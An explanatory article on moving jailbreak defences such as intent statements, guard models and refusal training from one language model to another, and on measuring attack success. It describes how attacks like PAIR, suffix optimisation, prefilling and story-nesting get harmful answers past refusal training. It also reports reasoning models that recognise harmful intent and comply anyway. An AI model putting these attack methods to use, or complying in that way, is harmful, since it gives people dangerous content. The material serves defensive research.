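# Transferring learned safety behaviour between language models

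## What is moved between models and how success is measured

Transferring learned safety behaviour between language models means taking what one model, the donor, has learned about harmful requests and using it to protect another, the recipient. Some transfers alter the recipient's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Others leave the recipient unmodified ("vanilla", in many papers) and protect it from outside. Transfer is attractive because safety training takes money and expertise and can make a model worse at other things, and because many people who run a model have no means of retraining it.

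### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions fit a very large body of existing text, and this objective does not favour refusal. When asked how to make a weapon, a pretrained model produces text that would plausibly follow the question on a web page, such as an answer or more questions.

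Instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect questions $q_i$ with good answers $y_i$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid s, q_i),$$

which makes each good answer more probable after its question. (The $s$ is an optional system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation.) Safety training can use the same machinery on different examples, harmful requests paired with refusals. In the account that Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, give of the usual recipe, developers either build safety into instruction tuning or add a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers receive scores and the high-scoring kind becomes more likely.

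Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that no separate rule enforces, and it can fail. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yeo and colleagues tested three models on 100 harmful requests. No model gave a fully harmful answer when the requests were worded plainly, but the most effective attack on each model drew fully harmful answers to between 90% and 99% of them. The researchers think this is partly because safety training often teaches a model only a habit of opening with a stock refusal.

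### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a disguised request, a model must detect that the request is harmful and turn that detection into a refusal. A model can have one of these abilities without the other, and a transfer method may carry over only one.

The most direct evidence comes from models' activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it reads and writes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations in three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the models accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier position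 and with other accepted requests at the later one.

Grouping is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They took harmless requests, appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction still produced "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

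Behavioural evidence points the same way, though less clearly. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) prompted models to state the intention behind a jailbreak before answering it. Among models that named the intention nearly every time, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat. A model can therefore state that a request seeks something dangerous and still supply it. The researchers scored some of the prompt sets by searching for refusal phrases, a crude method, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

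An intent statement is a short text in which a model describes what a request is really asking for. Transferring it gives the recipient model the intent behind the request, but the recipient must still do the refusing. A model with only a weak tendency to refuse may therefore gain little from it.

### Six carriers

Learned safety behaviour can travel in six forms. They differ above all in how much access to the recipient they demand.

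| Carrier | Access needed to the recipient | Is the recipient changed? | Possible through an API alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text placed in the prompt | Ability to add to its input | No | Yes |
| Guard model, a separate model that checks, blocks or rewrites inputs or outputs | Control of the traffic in and out | No | Yes |
| Word probabilities, corrected with those of other models | Next-token probabilities at each step, and a say in which token follows | No | Partly, where the provider exposes them |
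| Activation direction | Reading and altering activations while it runs | Weights no, activations yes | No |
| Weight difference, a trained model's weights minus those of the model it came from | The weights themselves | Yes | No |
| Training data written or selected by the donor | Ability to train it | Yes | Only through a fine-tuning service |

Anyone who holds the recipient's weights can use all six. Someone who reaches it only through an API, a service that takes in text and sends text back, can rely on prompt text and guard models, but may have only limited access to word probabilities. OpenAI's chat interface has a setting that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to the score of any chosen token before sampling, and another that returns the log-probabilities of the output. But the bias applies to a whole request, so a correction that varies from token to token would need a new call for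 each one. Support for these settings is also not guaranteed. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, parameter support can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A user's post on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

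OpenAI, at least, is also restricting the training route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model cannot start after May 7, 2026, and active customers lose the option on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Activation directions and weight differences remain unavailable to outsiders, although a provider could apply either to its own model.

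### Counting successful attacks

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer; lower is safer. The "harmful" in that definition hides a judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. For $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

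$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right],$$

where $y_{it}$ is the answer to request $q_i$ on attempt $t$ and $J$ is the judge's verdict. It is a fraction of requests, so one bad answer in a hundred tries can count as fully as a hundred.

Many papers have a judge model grade each answer and then apply a cut-off. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score harmfulness from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a successful attack. Such a strict threshold can make a defence look more effective than it is, so the ASR is best read alongside the mean score. When they tested a prompt-based defence on Llama-3.1-8B against an automated attack called PAIR, the ASR was 32% but the mean score was 7.0. If both figures cover the same answers, the 68% counted as failed attacks still averaged about 5.6.

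The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. Attacks that translate a request into a little-used language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the response contained none of the listed refusal phrases. When a Qwen3 model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, following instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the count fell to 4 of 150 (2.7%). The paper does not fully document which responses each judge received, so some of the gap may come from the judges scoring different responses. Most of it probably comes from responses that neither refused nor helped. In 31 of the 50 final Vicuna responses that the researchers reviewed, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

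Judges differ in more than strictness, so there is no simple way to convert one judge's scores into another's. In the same study, a fine-tuned classifier gave the translation attacks 62.7%, far above the Qwen3 grader, but gave a story-based attack 0% where the Qwen3 grader gave 37.3%.

Judges also differ in accuracy when people supply the reference answers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common judges on the same human-labelled responses. On a set of 400, the best agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. On a harder set of 330 with the outright refusals removed, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, which sounds respectable, yet more than a third of the answers it called successful were failures by the human labels. (The best performer came from the same work as one of the two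 datasets, which may have helped it a little, but it also led on the other.)

Even a single judge can mislead if it errs more often on one system than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected ASR is

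$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 for one system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. A transferred defence can cause this problem because it may change how the recipient's answers look (for example, by adding a statement of intent at the top) as well as what they contain.

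Attack success rates (ASRs) from different judges do not belong in one ranking, even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues judged one set of jailbreaks with GPT-3.5 and the others by refusal phrases, then averaged the results. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that span several conversation turns, recommends reporting the judge, using the same one in direct comparisons and checking new judges against existing ones.

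### What a defence costs

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so safety figures need to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain an alarming word. Yeo and colleagues measured over-refusal on 250 prompts from XSTest, a test set built for this purpose. One of their examples asks how to "smash" an exam.

Loss of general ability is the drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks once the defence is active. The same researchers measured it with ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). One of their results shows why a single benchmark is not enough. Wrapping each request in a reminder to be responsible barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's scores on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, but cut its GPQA accuracy from 61.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

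### The comparisons a transfer test needs

Showing that a recipient model gained something useful from the donor requires four comparisons in addition to a low attack success rate (ASR) after the transfer: no defence, a native defence, a meaningless control and an adaptive attack.

The baseline is the recipient model with no defence, tested on the same requests, with the same settings and the same number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because, if each has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plainly worded request from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its output highly variable, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 83% without a jailbreak.

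A native defence is the same kind of defence built for the recipient model itself. If a transferred defence halves the attack success rate (ASR) and the native version also halves it, the transfer lost nothing and the method itself is weak. If the native version instead brings the rate close to zero, much of the defence's effect was lost in the transfer.

Any intervention of the same form might also have worked. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their own method, which has a model write an intention before it answers. When they replaced the intentions with a placeholder or random tokens, the ASR on a set of human-written jailbreaks rose but stayed below 10%, much lower than without the defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, but the instruction to follow safety policy, which was still present in the second step, could also explain it. In either case, much of the protection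 did not depend on the content of the intention. Every carrier has a similar meaningless control, such as a random direction of equal length for an activation direction, or blocking the same share of requests at random for a guard model.

Such a control matters most when researchers reuse attacks that have already succeeded against the undefended recipient, as Yeo and colleagues did in their transfer test. Attacks selected this way have a success rate of about 100% before any defence is added, and some may be so brittle that any change to the input makes them fail.

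Reused prompts are also a poor test of how a defence performs against an attacker who knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the defended system, which here is the recipient model together with whatever was transferred to it. The two kinds of test give very different results in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and found none of them robust.

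### Recovered share

To put transfers of different kinds on one scale, it helps to ask how much of the native defence's benefit the borrowed one delivers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{ASR without defence} - \text{ASR with transfer}}{\text{ASR without defence} - \text{ASR with native defence}}$$

This measure is specific to this reference and is not standard in the field. In an invented example, the ASR is 80% without defence, 35% with the transferred defence and 20% with the native one. The recovered share is (80 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 45/60, or 0.75. If a meaningless control lowers the ASR to 50%, its recovered share is 30/60, or 0.5, so only the remaining 0.25 can be attributed to the transferred content.

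The ratio stays the same if the judge has the same error rates in all three conditions. Under the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, these errors shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, TPR − FPR, which cancels. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures would change the invented rates to 74%, 38% and 26%, but the ratio would still be 36/48, or 0.75. The cancellation fails if the defence changes the judge's error rates, and it does not extend to judges that define harm differently.

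A value above 1 means that the borrowed defence worked better than the native one, and a negative value means that it made the recipient easier to attack. The ratio is unreliable when the native defence achieves little. For example, with 100 requests and ASRs of 8%, 7% and 6%, a single answer accounts for the share of 0.5. Because the formula contains only ASRs, a transfer that makes the recipient refuse every request, including harmless ones, gets a share of 1 or more.

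## Training a model to state the intent of a request before answering

Most jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and surround it with material such as a novel to finish, a character to play or a list of rules for the reply. A model that first writes down what the request is really asking for has a plain statement of it in context when it starts to answer, and safety-trained models are good at refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly. Researchers first tried prompting models to do this and later trained them to do it.

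### Asking for the intent in a prompt

Intention Analysis, the prompting method of Zhang and colleagues, uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model must state the essential intention of the query, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It must begin with "The essential intention of the query is" and must not answer the query yet. In response to the second, with the whole exchange still in context, the model must answer the query while following its own safety rules.

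This worked very well on models from 2023 and early 2024. Across five weakly defended models, including Vicuna-7B and DeepSeek-67B-Chat, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8%. Another version uses less compute by putting both steps into one prompt. On a set of jailbreaks called SAP200, both versions reduced Vicuna-13B's rate from 65.4% to 1.1%. For ChatGLM-6B, the one-prompt version reduced the rate only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while the two-step version reduced it to 6.1%. Some models also became less helpful. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to everyday requests with those of an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate dropped from 78.8% to 69.6%.

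These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and many of the attacks were fixed prompts that nobody had adapted to the defence. When Yeo and colleagues tried Intention Analysis on newer models, it still stopped every attempt by DeepInception, a fixed template that hides the request in a story within a story. It did much worse against PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request until one version works. PAIR's attack success rate was 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 60% for GPT-4.1-mini.

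In one of their examples of the prompt failing, the attack asks for help with a novel whose hero breaks into a corporate network. Qwen's intention statement mentions the hacking but gives the novel as the purpose, and Qwen then supplies the steps. Zhang and colleagues would have counted this as a successful analysis, because they tested whether the reply began with the set phrase. (They found that replies with this opening did go on to identify the intention.) Their near-perfect recognition rates are therefore weak evidence that models recognise disguised intentions. They also suggested building the analysis into training, though mainly to avoid the extra step.

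### How Intent-FT builds its training examples

Intent-FT, the fine-tuning method of Yeo and colleagues, starts from 100 entries in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Each entry pairs a disguised prompt with the plain harmful request behind it. A teacher model receives both, so it only has to write the reasoning that leads from the disguised prompt to the plain request. It writes this reasoning in the voice of the model that will learn from it and ends with a sentence that begins "So the main intent of the instruction is to". The teacher then uses the disguised prompt and this intent statement to write a safe answer.

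In the finished example, the input is the disguised prompt alone, and the target output is the intent statement, enclosed in tags, followed by the safe answer. The paper is inconsistent about which teacher model wrote the intent statements, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one. According to the main text, DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the statements and the answers, but according to an appendix, GPT-4.1 wrote the statements.

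The researchers add five benign examples from a collection of reasoning problems for each harmful one. (For GPT-4.1-mini they used ten, to make OpenAI's automated moderation less likely to flag the data.) The benign examples also include intent statements, even though they have no hidden intent, because nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful and the model therefore has to write a statement every time. If only the harmful examples had statements, the model would learn to treat the opening tag as a cue for refusal, and since the tag appears with every request, it would tend to refuse everything. Yeo and colleagues had a similar problem with their system prompt, an instruction to work out the intention first and then answer safely. Adding it only to the harmful examples strengthened the defence but made the model much less useful, so they added it to all of them.

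They also chose not to have the statements label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label on a harmless request could lead directly to a refusal. In practice, the statements for harmful requests come close to labelling them anyway. The teacher's instructions identify the prompt as a jailbreak, and the trained models' statements explicitly mention attempts to bypass content restrictions.

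Training uses the same objective as ordinary instruction tuning. With $s$ for the system prompt, $q$ for the request, $\rho$ for the intent statement and $y$ for the answer, the loss on one example splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(\rho, y \mid s, q) = -\log p_\theta(\rho \mid s, q) \; - \; \log p_\theta(y \mid s, q, \rho).$$

The first part teaches the model to identify the intent behind a disguised request, and the second teaches it to give the right kind of answer after the intent has been stated. Intention Analysis relies on the model already being able to do both. Giving the statement of intent to an unmodified model supplies only $\rho$.

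Yeo and colleagues updated all the weights of the two open models, training for five epochs (passes through the data) on only 600 examples, 100 harmful and 500 benign. When the model is in use, the operator appends the opening tag to every request, which prompts the model to begin by stating the request's intent. This helps against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer so that the model will continue it. Intent-FT reduced the success rate of prefilling from 41% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 56% to 3% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

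### Results on three models

The main test used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. PAIR had three rounds of 15 parallel attempts at each request. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the attacker, rewriting the prompt each time based on the last reply and its score. A second attack, called Adaptive Attack, combines a hand-written template with a string of tokens at the end of the prompt and changes that string up to 200 times, with five restarts. The table gives the ASR in per cent. "Safety fine-tuning" means extra training on plainly worded harmful requests paired with refusals.

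| Model | Attack | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| | Suffix attack | 90 | 92 | 17 | 7 |
| | DeepInception | 49 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
| | Suffix attack | 99 | 94 | 92 | 49 |
| | DeepInception | 63 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| | Suffix attack | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
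| | DeepInception | 86 | 69 | 0 | 0 |

More training on plain refusals did almost nothing against PAIR. The models already refused the plain requests every time, so the extra examples taught them little. Training the models to state intent improved most on the Intention Analysis prompt on Qwen, where the prompt barely reduced the success of PAIR and the suffix attack. On Llama, the prompt already achieved most of the reduction, and training lowered PAIR's success by a further 13 requests in 100. The results include no measure of how much they would vary with retraining, so the smaller gap on Llama is less certain than the one on Qwen.

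The strict threshold for a successful attack makes some of these results look safer than they are. Against the suffix attack, the Intent-FT version of Qwen had a mean harmfulness score of 7.5, so the failed attacks still averaged about 5.1 if the score and the ASR cover the same answers. By the same calculation, failed PAIR attacks on the Intent-FT version of Llama averaged only about 2.3.

A bigger problem is that the suffix attack gets much poorer guidance against Intent-FT models than against others. Normally the attacker keeps changes that make a compliant first word more probable, so it can detect even small improvements. An Intent-FT model always opens with an intent statement, so there is no compliant first word to target. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave the attack a different goal for these models, an answer free of refusal phrases. Under this goal, a change that brings the model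 closer to complying may have no measurable effect if the model still refuses. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could instead search for a suffix that makes an innocent-sounding intent statement more probable. The rates of 7%, 49% and 0% probably understate what such an attacker would achieve. PAIR is a fairer test because its attacker works from the defended model's replies, whatever form they take.

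Yeo and colleagues also tested an attacker who can fine-tune the model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. This raised the ASR on plain requests to 71% for Llama and 70% for Qwen, while the ASR for the Intent-FT versions of both was 0%. The result assumes some help from the provider. In every condition, the researchers mixed ten safety examples into the attacker's data, and for Intent-FT these included intent statements. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could add these examples, but someone who has downloaded the weights would leave them out.

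### Costs and the number of examples

Intent-FT lowered Llama's score by 4.8 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 2.2 on GSM8K and 1.6 on GPQA. Qwen's score stayed level on ARC-Challenge and rose slightly on GSM8K and GPQA, while GPT-4.1-mini's scores changed by at most 1.3 points on any of the three. Intention Analysis and safety fine-tuning lowered Llama's GSM8K score more than Intent-FT did, by 6.0 and 6.3 points respectively.

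Training on intents looks best on over-refusal. On the XSTest prompts, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after Intent-FT than with no defence, and no other defence in the comparison reduced refusals for both models. Safety fine-tuning made over-refusal substantially worse. Intention Analysis also raised it, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its repeated safety reminders. The benign training examples probably explain much of the difference, since they outnumber the harmful ones five to one and show the model reading a request carefully and then helping. A drawback of Intent-FT is that the model writes a paragraph of analysis before even the most trivial answer. The researchers suggest that a classifier could switch the analysis on only when a request looks suspicious.

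To find out how many harmful examples the method needs, the researchers trained several versions of Llama with between 0 and 100 of them, always alongside the same 500 benign examples. Harmfulness fell steadily as the number of harmful examples rose, and about 60 were enough for a robust defence. They ran this test only on Llama. The suffix attack still succeeded against Qwen on nearly half the requests after training with all 100, so 60 may not be enough for other models.

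The version trained without harmful examples also serves as a control. It learned to write intent statements for benign requests but remained highly vulnerable. Writing intent statements is therefore not enough to protect a model, which also needs training examples that analyse disguised requests.

### Does the intent statement do the work?

The comparison with safety fine-tuning does not show whether the intent statements caused the improvement, because Intent-FT's training examples also contained jailbreaks, while the safety fine-tuning data had only plain requests. Training on 100 jailbreaks paired with simple refusals might have worked just as well. In an experiment closer to a fair test, the researchers took a pretrained Llama that had not been instruction-tuned and trained it on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful examples, with and without intent statements. The version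 with statements resisted PAIR much better, refused fewer harmless requests, and scored about the same on reasoning tests. But the researchers describe the version without statements as "similar to Safety-FT", so it is unclear whether its harmful prompts were still disguised.

No independent group appears to have repeated the Intent-FT experiments. The closest thing to a check is *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether intent statements help a model classify prompts as safe or harmful. Its models label prompts but don't answer them, so the study tests only whether a model can recognise harmful prompts.

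The AIMS dataset consists of 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, that a set of classifiers were unsure about. The classifiers were trained on part of WildGuardMix and then run on the remaining prompts. Human annotators wrote a one-sentence intent for each AIMS prompt and judged whether it was harmful, producing 1,724 annotations in all. Even two human annotators agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Intents that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the same prompts were less similar in meaning to the human intents (0.50) than the human intents were to each other (0.62). This is consistent with Intention Analysis performing poorly on difficult attacks, since a model asked for the intent may well produce the wrong one.

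The researchers scored classifiers by F1, averaged over five outside benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that get flagged. In the simplest comparison, a Llama trained to output the intent and then the label did clearly better than one trained on the same prompts to output only the label.

A more demanding comparison used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 analyses of each prompt, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. In one version, the score depended on the format and the label. In the other, it also depended on how closely the stated intent matched the human one, and a wrong label reduced the whole score to zero. Both models stated an intent every time, so the difference between them shows the effect of stating it accurately. Average F1 was 0.818 for the first and 0.836 for the second, the highest of any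 system in the study. GPT-5.4 without special training scored 0.815. The gain is modest and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but this is the best available evidence that accurate intents help.

Other results in the study are weaker than they look. In one experiment, larger teacher models wrote reasoning for smaller student models to imitate, and reasoning with an intent beat reasoning without one in 9 of 12 teacher-student pairs. But people wrote the intent in one condition and the teacher wrote it in another, and a win for either seems to have counted. If all three conditions were equally good, one of the two with an intent would score highest in about 8 of 12 pairs by chance. In another experiment, Ferrao and colleagues trained Llama to prefer the human intent over its own mistaken ones. The selected models scored 0.812 and 0.809, up from 0.792 before this stage, but the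 averages over ten batches of mistakes were 0.795 and 0.786, which is no real improvement.

The error analysis is more informative than those averages. When the basic classifier let harmful prompts through, it had often taken its statement of intent from the prompt's cover story. But for 6 of 71 harmless prompts that the basic classifier wrongly flagged and the model trained with reinforcement learning classified correctly, the two models stated the intent in much the same words and reached opposite verdicts. A correct intent statement therefore does not guarantee a correct verdict, even when the verdict is a single word directly after it.

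### Reasoning models and later methods

None of the models that Yeo and colleagues trained is a reasoning model. Reasoning models already think at length before answering, but they can still fail to act on the harmful intent they identify. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers gave such models a prompt in the style of Intention Analysis. The models often recognised the harmful intent explicitly, then solved the task anyway. The researchers attribute this to a habit of reasoning that puts solving the problem first, and conclude that changing the habit takes training.

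Several groups have tried such training. *ARMOR* (2025), which appeared a month before Intent-FT, adds a step before the intent statement, in which the model compares the prompt with a library of known jailbreak strategies and picks the closest match. The model then uses that strategy to work back to the core request and checks the request against a safety policy. Each step has a checkable answer, so the researchers could add a second training stage that rewards correct steps. Relying on a library is a weakness when an attack is new, although the library can grow.

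*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to identify harmful intent early in its reasoning. For harmful prompts, the reasoning reward multiplies a score for the overall safety of the reasoning by a score for how early the model identifies the harmful intent. The second score is zero if the model never identifies it, so reasoning that looks safe but misses the harmful intent gets no reasoning reward. Benign prompts have a separate reward for helpfulness, which serves much the same purpose as the benign examples in Intent-FT.

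Other researchers think that models can already infer the intent of a request and need only the right procedure to bring this ability out. *COIR*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, builds on the observation that models which accept images as well as text can already recognise harmful inputs and infer the true intent behind them. Its "chain-of-intention reasoning" uses this ability to detect harm before the model responds. *SAID* (2025), which needs no retraining, also has the model extract the intent itself, then tests the result with a safety prefix chosen in advance.

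*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful requests without having the model state their intent. A harmful answer has to be about the harmful request, even if the prompt disguises it. So while the model is writing, the method finds the parts of the prompt that best match the answer so far, discards the rest and measures how strongly the remaining text activates the model's refusal direction. If the score is too high, generation stops. The researchers report an ASR close to 5% on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. Unlike Intention Analysis, the method needs access to the model's activations.

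The task is easier for all of these methods when the prompt contains the whole harmful request, however well disguised. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of the request through a long text, so the model had to piece them together before it could refuse. The study tested two kinds of safety training designed for reasoning models, SafePath and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both gave perfect safety when the harmful request was in one place but were less reliable when it was scattered. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1. Nobody seems to have tested Intent-FT on fragmented requests, and each of its 100 training prompts contained the full request in disguise.

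## Giving an unmodified model text written by or tuned on another

An operator who cannot retrain a model can have another model read each request and add a statement of its intent to the prompt. The recipient then only has to refuse when that intent is harmful. This requires one extra model call per request.

One model's refusals can also serve as examples in another's prompt, and a search procedure can tune a defensive string on one model for use on many. None of these methods changes the recipient's weights, so their effect depends heavily on how the recipient responds to text it did not write.

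### Two Vicuna models read each other's analyses

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether Intention Analysis, their two-prompt method, would work better if a larger model did the analysing. They tried it with Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, letting each model answer on the basis of the other's analysis. Write $a$ for the instruction to identify the intention, $q$ for the request, $b$ for the later instruction to answer within the safety rules and $s$ for the system prompt. With donor $D$ and recipient $R$, the procedure is

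$$\rho_D \sim p_D(\cdot \mid s, a, q), \qquad y \sim p_R(\cdot \mid s, a, q, \rho_D, b).$$

The donor's analysis $\rho_D$ replaces the recipient's own first reply. When $D$ and $R$ are the same model, this is ordinary Intention Analysis, which serves as the native defence in the comparison. The table gives the ASR in per cent on two sets of jailbreaks. DAN contains prompts that circulated in online communities, and SAP200 contains prompts that researchers produced semi-automatically.

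| Recipient | Who wrote the analysis | DAN | SAP200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No analysis | 44.3 | 67.2 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 2.89 | 0.31 |
| | Vicuna-13B | 1.93 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-13B | No analysis | 54.7 | 65.4 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| | Vicuna-13B | 0.64 | 1.12 |

With the smaller model's analyses, Vicuna-13B had a recovered share of (54.7 − 1.25) / (54.7 − 0.64), or 98.9%, on DAN and 98.8% on SAP200. With the larger model's analyses, Vicuna-7B recovered 102.3% on DAN and 99.5% on SAP200. These differences are too small to show which model is the better donor. On the full DAN set of 1,560 prompts, the gap between 1.25% and 0.64% would be about ten prompts. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the 7B model analyses intentions well enough to replace the 13B model's own analysis, which would save some computation.

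These results are excellent, but the test was about as easy as a transfer test can be. Both Vicunas are Llama models fine-tuned on the same 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT, so the result shows transfer between model sizes, but not between model families or models with different training data. Also, neither model had learned to analyse intentions. The prompt made an ordinary chat model write the analysis, and the other model received its interpretation of the request.

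The harmful intent of the attacks was also easy to recognize. DAN's 1,560 prompts combine only 24 jailbreak texts with 65 forbidden questions, and each prompt states its question openly. SAP200 prompts can be even easier. In one of the paper's examples, the attack is a request for a message recruiting helpers for a fake animal charity, and it ends with the stated goal of making a language model produce content that promotes fraud. Vicuna-7B's "analysis" repeats that last sentence almost word for word, which either donor could have done.

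The SAP200 results also have a scoring problem. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list, and the list includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical". Both of their prompts mention ethics or rules, which probably makes such words more common in all kinds of answers, including harmful ones. The DAN column is more trustworthy because GPT-3.5 graded those answers for harmfulness on five levels, and its judgments agreed with human ones for 93% of the undefended answers and 99% of the defended answers that the researchers checked.

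What worries me most about the 98.9% is the text that Vicuna-7B passes on.

 

In all three of the paper's worked examples with this model, the analysis includes a refusal as well as the intention, although the instruction asked only for the intention. Vicuna-13B therefore receives a conversation in which the previous turn, presented as its own, already contains a refusal, followed by an instruction to answer within its safety restrictions. The natural continuation is to refuse again, so the experiment may have measured how well a refusal transfers, with the intent statement contributing little.

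### Statements from models trained to write them

Yeo and colleagues ran a more varied test. Their donors were the three Intent-FT models, which had learned to state intents from training examples, and their recipients were the unmodified versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini. Pairing each donor with each recipient gives nine pairs, six of which join different model families. The statements are also easier to pass on without the refusal, because an Intent-FT model writes its statement between tags and refuses only after the closing tag.

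For attacks, the researchers took the PAIR prompts that had already drawn a fully harmful answer (a score of 10) from the unmodified models, added the donor's intent statement to each as extra context, and ran the recipient again. They counted a request as broken if any of its prompts still drew an answer scoring 10.

GPT-4.1-mini gained near-perfect protection and Llama's ASR fell substantially, but Qwen, the third recipient, gained little. In an appendix, under the heading "Intentions are Universally Useful", Yeo and colleagues write that the benefit extends across types of prior training and across architectures. The Qwen result contradicts this, unless "universal" refers only to the donors. All three trained models may well write reliable statements, but whether those statements are useful depends on the recipient.

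The researchers attribute Qwen's small gain to weaker initial safety training, citing its higher ASR without a defence. Their figures only partly support this. PAIR succeeded on 99% of requests to undefended Qwen and 98% to undefended GPT-4.1-mini, yet the two models were at opposite extremes in the transfer test. DeepInception succeeded more often on GPT-4.1-mini (86%) than on Qwen (63%). Only the suffix attack succeeded much more often on Qwen (99%) than on GPT-4.1-mini (63%), as the researchers' explanation would predict. General ability doesn't explain why Qwen did worse than Llama, either. Without a defence, Qwen scored about two points higher than Llama on ARC-Challenge and GSM8K and one point lower on GPQA.

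Qwen does stand out in how little any added text helps it against PAIR. These are the success rates when PAIR attacked each model afresh with a prompt-based defence in place:

| Recipient | No defence | Reminder to be responsible | Two examples of refusals | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 48 | 91 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99 | 97 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
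| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 | 74 | 94 | 60 | 40 |

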